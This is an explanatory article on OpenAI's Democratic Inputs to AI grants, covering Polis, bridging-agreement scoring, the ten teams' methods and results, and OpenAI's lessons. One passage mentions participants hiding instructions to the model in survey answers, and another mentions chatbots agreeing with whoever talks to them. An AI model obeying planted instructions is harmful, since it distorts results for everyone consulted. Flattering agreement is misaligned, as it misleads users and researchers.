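# OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant program and its ten experiments

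## What did OpenAI ask for, and whom did it fund?

Through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant program, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid outside teams to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced the program on 25 May 2023 and offered ten grants of $100,000 each. The winners, who included university computer scientists and a Philippine newsroom, built and tested their prototypes that summer and autumn. In January 2024, OpenAI published what it had learned and formed an internal team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

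### Who decides what a chatbot will say

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published three months before the program, describes the two stages of training that shape ChatGPT's behavior. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of internet text, and picks up grammar, facts and many biases. In the second, fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples to change how it behaves. At the time, human reviewers rated possible answers according to guidelines that OpenAI wrote. Some guidelines were narrow (do not complete requests for illegal content) and others very broad (avoid taking a position on controversial topics). The model then generalized from the ratings to questions that no reviewer had seen.

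A model behavior policy is a written rule for how a model should respond to a kind of request. Writing a good one is harder than it looks. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a member of one of the funded teams, gave an example in *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk that OpenAI recorded. A policy might require the model to consider both sides of controversial political issues. If a Canadian user then asks how the Green Party's position on carbon emissions compares with those of the New Democrats, the Liberals and the Conservatives, the policy doesn't help the model because there are four sides.

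Law leaves open most questions about how AI should behave. A statute can forbid defamation, but it will not settle whether an assistant asked about a politician's views should stay neutral, refuse, or answer and cite sources. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the program's founding document, included that among its sample questions. Another was whether an image generator asked for "a CEO", with no other details, should draw much the same sort of person each time or a varied range of people, and what should decide this. A third was when, if ever, an assistant should offer emotional support. People disagree about all of these, and a company that releases one model worldwide chooses an answer to each, whether or not it consults anyone.

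OpenAI had already argued in its February post that people should collectively make many of the decisions about a model's default behavior and outer limits. If OpenAI made them all alone, the post said, it would break its charter's promise to avoid undue concentration of power. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described the problem in much the same way two years later. Teddy Lee, a product manager who helped run the grants, gave business reasons too, telling OpenAI's audience in 2024 that public input could build trust, keep models from provoking harsher legislation, and make them more useful, and so easier to sell, in local markets.

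### Colin Megill and Polis

In early May 2023, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and six colleagues met at the company's headquarters with Colin Megill, whose help Zaremba wanted. Megill had spent more than a decade working on Polis, an open-source platform for public deliberation that he co-founded. TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024) reports that Megill thought democracy had barely evolved in centuries, and that voters have to fit their many beliefs into one vote every few years.

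On 22 May OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, previewed the idea at an event in San Francisco. According to The Business Standard's *OpenAI is exploring collective decisions on AI, like Wikipedia entries*, he compared it to Wikipedia, where people with very different views have to agree on a single article. Goldman Sachs, which co-hosted the event, recorded him asking how to build a system on top of the internet "that gets great input". That November the chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed a larger hope, for "mass-scale direct democracy" in which AI would chat with everybody and learn their actual preferences. Perrigo, who reported the TIME story, published the remark in a newsletter of the same title.

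Several of the funded projects resemble Polis, and one used it directly. On Polis, a convener such as a ministry describes a topic and usually enters a few opening statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) uses the toy example of whether cats or dogs make better pets. A participant sees one short statement at a time, such as "Dogs are more loyal", and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to each other, but anyone who finds a view missing can submit a new statement of up to 140 characters, which goes to other participants either immediately or after the convener approves it.

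*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the arithmetic behind the cards. The software keeps a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most. People who vote alike land close together on the map, and a clustering algorithm divides them into two to five opinion groups.

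Polis also scores each statement for agreement across those groups. For a group *g* and a statement *c*, it estimates the chance that a member agrees:

P(g, c) = (1 + members of g who agreed with c) / (2 + members of g who voted on c)

The statement's score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. In an invented example, one group has 80 people, another has 20, and everyone votes. Statement A gets 76 votes in the large group and 2 in the small one, while statement B gets 56 and 14. A is more popular overall, by 78 votes to 70, but it scores 0.939 × 0.136, or about 0.13, while B scores 0.695 × 0.682, or about 0.47. A large group cannot give a statement a high score by its numbers alone, as the makers intended. Small and colleagues describe the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

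The best-known use of Polis is in Taiwan, where the consultation platform vTaiwan ran conversations on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Civic technologists built vTaiwan at the request of the country's digital minister. Local and national governments in several countries have also used Polis, as have political movements. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, drew 33,547 participants.

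The resulting map is less neutral than it looks. Gelauff analyzed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants, and found that conveners shape the outcome when they choose the opening statements, how strictly to moderate, and whom to invite. Design choices in the software, such as the cap of five groups, also shape it. Participants had access to less than half of a conversation's statements. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes instead of relying on the groups Polis reports.

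### The call of 25 May 2023

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides on an outcome by a transparent method. Footnotes explained each of these elements but left applicants considerable latitude.

The most obvious way to represent a population is to choose a sample of participants whose demographic mix matches it. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that citizens' assemblies use such a sample to reason through a contentious issue and produce recommendations. Asking a product's users is easier, but it gives a different answer. Saffron Huang, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that was OpenAI's partner on public input, warned in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023) that talking only to users might find the most enthusiastic people. She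 also wondered whether to ask a sample of everyone or the people whom the technology would affect most. OpenAI did not choose between these in its call for proposals. It suggested that a question about a minority might need extra members of that minority, and that a question about children might need teachers and psychologists.

Deliberation is discussion in which participants hear each other's reasons and may revise their views before deciding. The call's footnote set a fairly demanding standard, under which all sides should understand the arguments and participants should end up either closer to consensus or with a better understanding of why they differ. Polis meets this standard only loosely, since its participants read other people's statements but cannot question them. OpenAI still listed it among the approaches that inspired the program, along with Wikipedia and Community Notes, Twitter's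 system of user-written corrections.

In its call, OpenAI listed several possible rules for making the decision, including majority voting, elected representatives, a randomly chosen jury, and liquid democracy, in which each person may vote directly or give their vote to someone else.

OpenAI wanted methods that could run online with large numbers of people, though it admitted that something would be lost without face-to-face discussion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff as one between meaningful deliberation for a few people and superficial participation for many. A citizens' assembly is an example of the first, and a mass online vote is an example of the second. OpenAI encouraged applicants to use AI to avoid this tradeoff, such as by helping large numbers of people communicate with each other.

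Teams could choose from a list of policy questions or write their own, but the questions had to concern model behavior. OpenAI set this limit because it could change a model according to a recommended policy and compare the new version with the old in a controlled test. The limit excluded the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits, as OpenAI acknowledged in the call. It also excluded the decision whether to release a model at all, although OpenAI wrote in the same document that the deployment of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Within model behavior, OpenAI cared less about the answers than about better ways of reaching them.

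The experiments were "not (at least for now)" binding, meaning that OpenAI had not committed to follow their outcomes. OpenAI described the program as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. It also said applicants should guard against participation washing, the use of limited public involvement to make decisions look legitimate without sharing control over them. Critics later accused the program itself of this; *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that the grantees' role was purely advisory.

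The timing invited some suspicion. Reporting on the launch for Reuters, Bensinger noted that OpenAI had been leading calls for AI regulation but had recently threatened to leave the European Union over its draft AI law. He also noted that AI engineers' salaries easily topped $100,000, so one grant might not have covered one engineer's salary for a year.

### Terms, selection and the ten teams

Anyone could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science. Applications closed on 24 June 2023, and OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 14 July. Each winning team would then have fourteen weeks, until 20 October, to build a working prototype, engage at least 500 participants and publish a report. Teams had to release all their code under an open-source license. OpenAI's criteria for judging proposals included how a team would measure its own success, keep out trolls and fake accounts,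 consider minority opinions, and produce actionable results.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winning teams. Far more than ten were qualified, so the committee picked for a spread of backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries. Lee told VentureBeat, in *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, that the grants were partly meant to show what people already working in the field would choose to focus on. The field was small, and Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist whom OpenAI thanked in the call's acknowledgments, was also on one of the winning teams.

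Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the program, had the teams describe their methods on "process cards", which listed a method's inputs, outputs, side effects and evaluation criteria, much as AI developers document their models. "Run reports" recorded what happened in each pilot. His reason, given at a Demo Day in September 2023, was that an AI company could adopt a process only if it knew where the process fitted among its existing decisions. The teams presented their prototypes there to each other, to OpenAI staff and to researchers from universities and other AI companies. In the transcript, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), one OpenAI speaker asked who has the authority and legitimacy to create such a system, and said that this was why the company had given the teams the task.

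The table follows the project list in the code repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for the program. That list gives people's names but not their institutions, so the middle column shows the main affiliation of each team's leading members, mostly as listed at Demo Day.

| Project | Lead institution | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Experts and lay people build a collection of example requests and judge how an assistant should respond to them |
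| Collective Dialogues for Democratic Policy Development | Remesh, a company that makes software for large group discussions | Many people answer open questions online and vote on each other's answers; AI tools help turn areas of agreement into a policy |
| Deliberation at Scale | Dembrane, leading a mostly Dutch consortium | Small groups talk by video call with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Institute for Meaning Alignment | A chatbot draws out people's values, which go into a map that developers can use to fine-tune a model |
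| Aligned | Energize AI | Large numbers of people develop guidelines on a live platform, with an algorithm modeled on Community Notes |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard University | A language model helps condense many written opinions into a short list of statements, with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation |
| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Underserved groups make decisions about AI under different voting schemes borrowed from online communities that govern themselves by token |
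| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler, a Philippine news organization | Linked online and in-person discussions explore people's views on polarizing topics |
| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | African artists supply images and descriptions of their work for training AI models, and receive payment |
| Bridging the Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House, a London policy institute | An adapted vTaiwan process connects Polis conversations with face-to-face meetings |

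## How did five teams turn many people's views into guidance for a model?

Five of the ten teams tried to turn many people's opinions into guidance a developer could use to shape a model's answers. Collective Dialogues and Aligned looked for rules that people on opposing sides could accept. Generative Social Choice produced a short list of statements that may contradict each other, Democratic Fine-Tuning collected values, and Case Law for AI Policy collected worked examples.

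### Rules that opposing groups accept

In a collective dialogue on the Remesh platform, a moderator might ask how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice. Each participant types an answer, then reads some of the other answers, marks those they agree with, and picks the better answer in each of several pairs. Each participant can vote on only a small fraction of several hundred answers, so software predicts the missing votes.

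*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-step process built on this. It begins with a dialogue among 250 to 300 people, who read background material, discuss the issue and say what they want the assistant to do.

In the second step, software ranks their answers by max-min bridging agreement, which is the agreement in whichever group likes the answer least:

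b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. In an invented example with three groups of equal size, 90% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 40% of Republicans agree with answer A, while 66%, 64% and 62% agree with answer B. A has higher average agreement (70% to 64%), but B has higher bridging agreement (62% to 40%). Polis has a similar aim, but it multiplies the groups' scores together and forms its groups from the votes, whereas Konya and colleagues defined theirs by age, gender, religion, race and political party.

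GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, summarizes the top answers and drafts 30 to 40 policy clauses. Each clause's score is how strongly the best supporting answer implies it, multiplied by that answer's bridging agreement. For instance, a draft clause on linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The facilitators then choose 7 to 15 clauses by hand, which gives them considerable influence over the result.

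Experts revise the draft in the third step. Doctors noticed that the medical policy didn't define the "trusted sources" the assistant was supposed to rely on, so the team added a ranking that runs from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. In the fourth step, 250 to 300 people criticize the revised text in a second dialogue, and the team amends it and collects the most widely shared reasons for and against it. Finally, about 1,000 people read the policy and those reasons, then vote on each clause and on the whole.

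The team ran the process three times with US participants, and each run took about two weeks. The costs below cover only recruiting participants.

| Policy | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Support in the least favorable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

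The team chose vaccines as a hard test because the subject divides Americans by party. Even among Republicans, the least favorable group, 72% supported the policy, compared with 87% of Democrats.

A vote on a finished text with no alternative on the ballot shows only that people find the text acceptable. A policy written by OpenAI's own staff might have done as well. Clauses that require little also win approval more easily. In the war policy, 92% supported a clause saying that the guidelines should be updated regularly. In the medical policy, only 63% supported the clause telling the assistant to offer research-based information but no diagnosis or treatment advice, and 64% supported the doctors' ranking of sources. No one voted on how a model behaves under these policies. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a directly usable policy would often need tighter wording, and that they had no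 objective measure of quality.

Participants were also unusually favorable toward AI. In the final medical vote, 31% were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Among the excited participants, 87% supported the policy, compared with 54% of the concerned. Konya and colleagues concede that true support could be as much as 10% lower. Weighting the medical vote to match Pew's proportions would lower support for the policy from 75% to about 66%.

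OpenAI reported that a few people in every session thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and they stayed unhappy throughout. They were too few to affect a majority vote. Bridging agreement didn't protect them either, because they were spread thinly across every age band and party and so barely lowered any demographic group's score. Konya and colleagues mention forming groups from voting patterns instead, which might have made these people visible.

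Aligned, Energize AI's platform, comes closer to that alternative. Participants rate proposed guidelines. Its method, borrowed from Community Notes, estimates each person's viewpoint from their ratings, without data on age or party, and gives high scores to guidelines that people with opposing viewpoints both rate well.

Any search for agreement across divides risks rewarding vagueness, since people can easily support a statement that commits them to nothing. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, the paper on Democratic Fine-Tuning, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make this objection to bridging methods in general. They cite an exercise in which Anthropic, another AI company, used Polis to collect principles for a model. One of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

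### A short list that represents disagreement

The Harvard team wanted a short list of statements that described the views of each sizable group well, rather than a single text that everyone could accept. Ordinary voting rules choose among options already proposed. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write new options, and proved that the resulting list is fair under certain assumptions.

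Their method queries the model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a participant would rate a new statement, based on what that person wrote in a survey. In a generative query, the model is given a group of participants and a number *r*, and should write the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. With *r* = 20, this means a statement that at least 20 of them will like as much as possible.

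The team's standard of fairness is balanced justified representation. Suppose a list of five statements represents 100 people, with each statement assigned to 20 of them. The list is unfair if some 20 people would all rate another statement at, say, "very well" or higher, while each rates their own assigned statement lower. The standard therefore protects any like-minded group of 20, but not a group of 10. Because every statement represents the same number of people, a view held by 60 of the 100 should take up about three of the five places.

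The procedure for meeting this standard is short:

1. Ask the model for the statement that maximizes the 20th-highest rating among all 100 people.
2. Assign to it the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

To see why it works, suppose that 20 people have a justified complaint because all of them would rate some missing statement "very well" or higher. Consider the round in which the procedure first set one of them aside. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the model could have offered the missing statement. The statement it offered instead must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of "very well" or higher. The person set aside was one of the 20 people who rated that statement highest, and so rated it "very well" or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

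The proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly, which real models don't do. When Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's ratings and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, predict it, the average error was 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. When two ratings differed, the predictions ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. The model was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the team used a clustering algorithm to find the groups and had the model write statements for them.

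The team's trial for OpenAI's program concerned chatbot personalization, or how far a chatbot should adapt its answers to the user. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the team surveyed 100 US residents, generated five statements, and had a new sample of 100 people rate them. Each statement consisted of a rule, a reason and an example. Seven of the 100 raters felt relatively badly represented by their assigned statement. Four of the seven did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe.

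The better-known figures come from a 2024 trial on abortion policy, held after the grant period. This trial replaced the personalization trial in later versions of the paper. It had the same design, with 100 people to generate the statements and another 100 to judge them. Of the judges, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" (54) or "excellently" (30). Only one chose a level below "well".

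Those ratings somewhat overstate how well the method did, because the team matched judges to statements in the way that made the average rating highest. A baseline list, rated by the same people under the same kind of matching, got 78 ratings in the top two levels, so most of the satisfaction did not depend on the team's procedure. The difference in fairness was clearer. The largest group with a common complaint against the team's list, judged by the statements on the baseline list, had five members. The largest such group for the baseline list had nine, and a violation of the fairness standard would take a group of 20.

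Three of the five abortion statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Together they give a fair picture of American opinion, but to turn them into a policy for model behavior, someone still has to decide whether a model should present all five positions, choose one, or decline to discuss abortion. Fish and colleagues also warn that participants could hide instructions to the model in their survey answers. As a safeguard, they suggest having participants vote on each other's statements alongside the generated list, and adopting the list only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

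In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole list. They also proved guarantees that weaken gradually as the model's errors grow. Their tool, PROSE, outperformed four baseline methods on datasets drawn from drug reviews and a Polis conversation.

### Values and precedents

Democratic Fine-Tuning starts from the reasons behind people's opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that a person uses to make a choice and that matters to them for its own sake. When someone chooses a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, whether the place allows for an intimate conversation is a value, while whether it is open is only a practical condition.

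Participants begin with a request a chatbot might receive. The trial used three requests, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 interviewer asks what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asks about their own past choices and what they paid attention to when making them. It then writes a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, while another wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

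Participants then compare the cards. GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and participants say whether that person has become wiser. When a majority says yes, the software draws a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and links make up the moral graph. To find the leading values, the team used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to. A value can therefore rank highly because it improves on another well-regarded value, even if few people voted for it directly.

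The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. The graph had 85 values and 100 links. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented. After seeing one value that others judged wiser than their own and one judged less wise, 89% thought their own value's position was fair. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though it is a single example.

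It is less clear whether such values are specific enough to guide an answer. The team showed participants cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But a card that applies equally well to an abortion, a homework dispute and a question about weapons may be too general to settle any of them. The software had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, which could have brought the two figures closer together.

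The stories are another weak point. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the team does not know how much a persuasive story can sway people. In April 2024, the team was still fine-tuning a model on a larger graph and did not know whether users would like the result.

The University of Washington team addressed the problem of generality by working from specific requests. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare their approach to case law, in which judges decide a new dispute partly by its similarity to earlier ones. They collected 33 seed cases about legal advice, many from a Reddit forum, and discussed them in six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers in the United States and Britain.

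In one case, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free, and the company makes money from small purchases, advertisements and the sale of user data. The lawyers said a suitable answer would depend on several facts, including whether any users were minors, whether the company operated in states with privacy laws, and whether its advertising partners also collected data. GPT-4 wrote three variants of the request based on the last of these facts. The advertisers collect no data in the first, collect data but don't share it in the second, and share it with the company in the third.

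Members of the public then judge five possible responses to each variant: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, and a follow-up question. They rate how appropriate each one is and how likely it is to harm them or others. They can also edit a case that makes no sense. The cases and judgments form a case repository, which a model can use when it receives a similar request.

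In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether precedents work better than written rules, though on different tasks. People from three Reddit communities decided whether to remove comments, and people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. Some decisions relied on written guidelines. For the others, software retrieved similar past cases, the person or a language model marked which of them applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision. Decisions based on precedents were significantly more accurate in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The gain appeared only when the decision had to follow the precedents.

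This method suits moderation because a community's past decisions provide a standard for checking new ones. Legal advice from a chatbot has no such record, and the judgments that would create one depend on whom the organizers invite. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the team has to decide in advance who counts as an expert. Written principles also have a political advantage. *Constitutional AI*, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a model on a short list of them, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. A repository of cases is also open to inspection, but a citizen would have to read a great many to learn the policy.

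## How did the other five teams widen participation, and what did all ten show?

The other five teams worked mainly on who gives opinions and what those people hear beforehand, because a policy, a list of statements or a map of values depends on both. Dembrane and Rappler put AI moderators into small group discussions. The Inclusive.AI, Recursive Public and Ubuntu-AI teams approached particular communities instead of relying on a general sample.

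### AI moderators in small groups

The team behind Deliberation at Scale, also called Common Ground, thought that people treat a proposal differently when they discuss it with others than when they vote on it alone. Its web app randomly assigned participants from a representative sample to video calls in groups of three or four. An AI moderator guided each call, and the group decided on principles for AI. Moats and Ganguly interviewed team members for *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program*, a review of the whole program. Team members admitted that the moderator could be clunky but thought that most participants enjoyed the calls, and participants said they had learned from them.

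As well as AI-moderated groups, Rappler ran human-moderated groups, some of them in person, so that people with little access to technology could still take part by speaking to a moderator. In its chat room, aiDialogue, ChatGPT acted as a moderator called Rai, which asked how AI should be governed, followed up on the answers and suggested policy ideas based on them. Rappler (2023) told volunteers to expect an online session of about an hour and a half. Rappler kept the groups small, with members of similar backgrounds, which made it easier to trace each policy idea to what someone had said.

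By 19 October 2023, Rappler had held 15 consultations, four of which combined human and AI moderation, and had collected 95 initial policy ideas. Its summary gives the number of sessions but not the number of people who took part. Participants recognized that an AI moderator could reach far more people, but more of them found the human-moderated sessions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy.

Rappler transcribed those sessions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, and found that some of its errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages, significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. Software was therefore more likely to misreport participants in the sessions they trusted more. The policy ideas also needed work by human experts before anyone could enforce them.

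Years of covering disinformation also led Rappler's journalists to worry that if a propaganda network has already shaped public opinion, even an honest survey may only measure how well the propaganda worked. Rappler still went on using its tool. In DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, an interviewee from Rappler says that local governments have used the tool to consult residents before making policy, and that Rappler also earns money from AI-powered market research.

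### Communities that a general sample can miss

Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added an AI feature that described photographs. The feature later stopped describing people in them. Nobody had consulted the users, and many blind people protested. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues cite this as an example of a design decision that the people most affected should have had a say in.

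Their experiment had 183 participants. The first round involved 102 people from the Global South, mostly from South Asian countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the second involved blind people in the United States. Participants looked at a picture that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed stereotypes with a chatbot and then with each other in a forum. Finally, they voted on four options: keep the model as it was, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to requests.

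The team randomly assigned people to one of four voting schemes. Half used a weighted ranking and half used quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same option costs more than the last. In its standard form, *n* votes cost *n*² tokens, so a person with 100 tokens can cast ten votes for one option or five for each of four. Under each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants had 80% of them, as early members of token-based online communities often do. Each person in that fifth had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, but could cast at most four times as many votes under quadratic voting.

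The grant report concluded that different voting schemes produced different winners. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller figures, which provide weaker support for this. In the Global South group, tracking preferences received the largest average share of tokens under all four schemes. The voting method mainly affected the share for using more information about the user, which was about 27% under ranking and 15% under quadratic voting. Among the blind participants, tags came first under three schemes and preference tracking under the fourth, but each scheme had only 18 to 20 voters, and the effect of the voting method was not statistically significant.

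Participants considered quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic combination. On a five-point scale, quadratic voters rated their method 0.39 points fairer than the other participants rated ranking. They also gave lower ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties, although these measures are poorly suited to a single online vote. In both papers, some coefficients have the opposite sign from the conclusion in the text, so the finer comparisons need caution.

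The discussions revealed views and behavior that a poll might have missed. Neither group rejected stereotypes outright, and one American argued that a female nurse made sense because 86% of nurses are women. A participant from the Global South objected that the nurse was standing too close to the CEO, an objection that Sharma and colleagues did not hear from any American. They also noticed that people gave the chatbot scattered opinions, but with each other they were more considered and disagreed more. They suspected this was partly because the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. According to Moats and Ganguly, another of the ten teams found language models too deferential to ask tough follow-up questions.

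The Recursive Public team wanted consultation to continue as AI changes, with each discussion building on the results of the last. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212, all of which used Polis. The international group proposed priorities for governing AI. The youth and Taiwanese groups discussed whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights should vary with local law and culture.

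| Group | Topic | Statements | At least 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local culture | 75 | 43 |
| Youth | Human rights and local culture | 51 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues infer that people who agree on broad questions may divide over narrower ones. But the groups were made up of different people, and there was a large gap between Taiwan and the youth group on the same topic, so the topic cannot be the whole explanation. The youth group was also less divided than its total suggests, because its members agreed in rejecting some statements. For example, they voted 207 to 55 against having ChatGPT give different answers on women's rights in different countries.

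The team then used Talk to the City to organize the international group's statements. This tool uses a language model to extract arguments and groups them by meaning, while Polis groups people by how they vote. Analysts found broad support for a permanent international forum on AI regulation and broad opposition to a world agency supervising AI. They named the clusters themselves and acknowledged that other analysts might have interpreted them differently.

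Only the Taiwanese group held an in-person meeting. About 40 people attended. The team told OpenAI's Demo Day audience that the attendees included Indigenous people, new immigrants and officials from agencies that deal with AI. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should have the final say. Afterwards 36 more people joined the online discussion.

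Ubuntu-AI, whose team included researchers in Michigan and Uganda, worked with African artists to design an image-generation platform that would credit and pay them for their work. A model would learn from their art with their consent, and the system would trace each new image back to the artists it drew on. The payments would depend on accurate tracing. At Demo Day, a team member gave the example of a woman weaving a basket in Ethiopia and argued that value should return to people like her and to the ecosystem that supplies her materials. The platform would give artists some control over their own work but no say in what ChatGPT tells its users.

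### OpenAI's lessons of January 2024

Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee set out the program's lessons for OpenAI on 16 January 2024. They credited several only to "some" or "many" teams and gave few figures, so support varies a good deal between lessons.

OpenAI reported that many teams found public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Eloundou and Lee did not name a team that had measured this or say how large the changes were. Some of the movement could be chance, because two random samples of 300 people, about the size of a Collective Dialogues session, can easily differ by eight percentage points when nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, a team would have to question the same people twice. If opinion is that changeable, a single consultation soon goes out of date. OpenAI concluded that a process should either uncover people's more lasting values or run often enough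 to detect changes.

Better evidence supports the lesson that people recruited online lean optimistic about AI. Konya and colleagues found this when they compared Collective Dialogues' participants with a national survey. Other teams' participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Half of Recursive Public's international group worked in or around AI, and 52% of Inclusive.AI's participants used tools such as ChatGPT almost daily. This optimism matters because, as OpenAI noted, people who are more optimistic about AI are also more supportive of how AI models behave.

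According to OpenAI, most teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, because recruitment platforms rarely reach them. Its main example was Rappler's trouble with transcription, but that shows a different problem, since the software mistranscribed people who had already joined. OpenAI mentioned Ubuntu-AI's payments as a way to encourage participation but did not report whether they brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Even though Inclusive.AI sought out underserved groups, 73% of its participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

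OpenAI's point that consensus can conflict with diversity is mainly about what a process is for. Collective Dialogues, Aligned and Recursive Public looked for proposals that opposing groups could support, while Generative Social Choice kept several positions. No experiment could show that one of these aims is correct. OpenAI also cited Inclusive.AI's finding that people prefer methods that give everyone an equal say and register how strongly they feel. That finding rests on mixed ratings from one experiment.

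OpenAI's more hopeful lesson was that taking part made people more confident in the public's ability to help guide AI, and it cited Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale. OpenAI did not say how much confidence rose or whether the effect lasted, and greater confidence does not mean that the public is good at the task. Some participants were uneasy about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when a team was using it. Collective Dialogues found that people still trusted the process when it included human steps, such as expert editing and a final vote, which fits the preference for human moderators at Rappler.

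### Six assumptions behind the program

Moats and Ganguly read OpenAI's call and the ten teams' reports, and contacted every team. Six replied by interview or email: Deliberation at Scale, Ubuntu-AI, Democratic Fine-Tuning, Case Law, Generative Social Choice and Recursive Public. Collective Dialogues and Aligned, which fit the reviewers' description of the program especially well, did not reply.

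The reviewers found six assumptions that most of the projects shared: participation must work at large scale, it concerns a single general-purpose model, one form of participation will suit everyone, its purpose is to extract abstract principles, people should reach consensus on those principles, and participants should be representative of the public. They noticed several of these only because one team had done something different.

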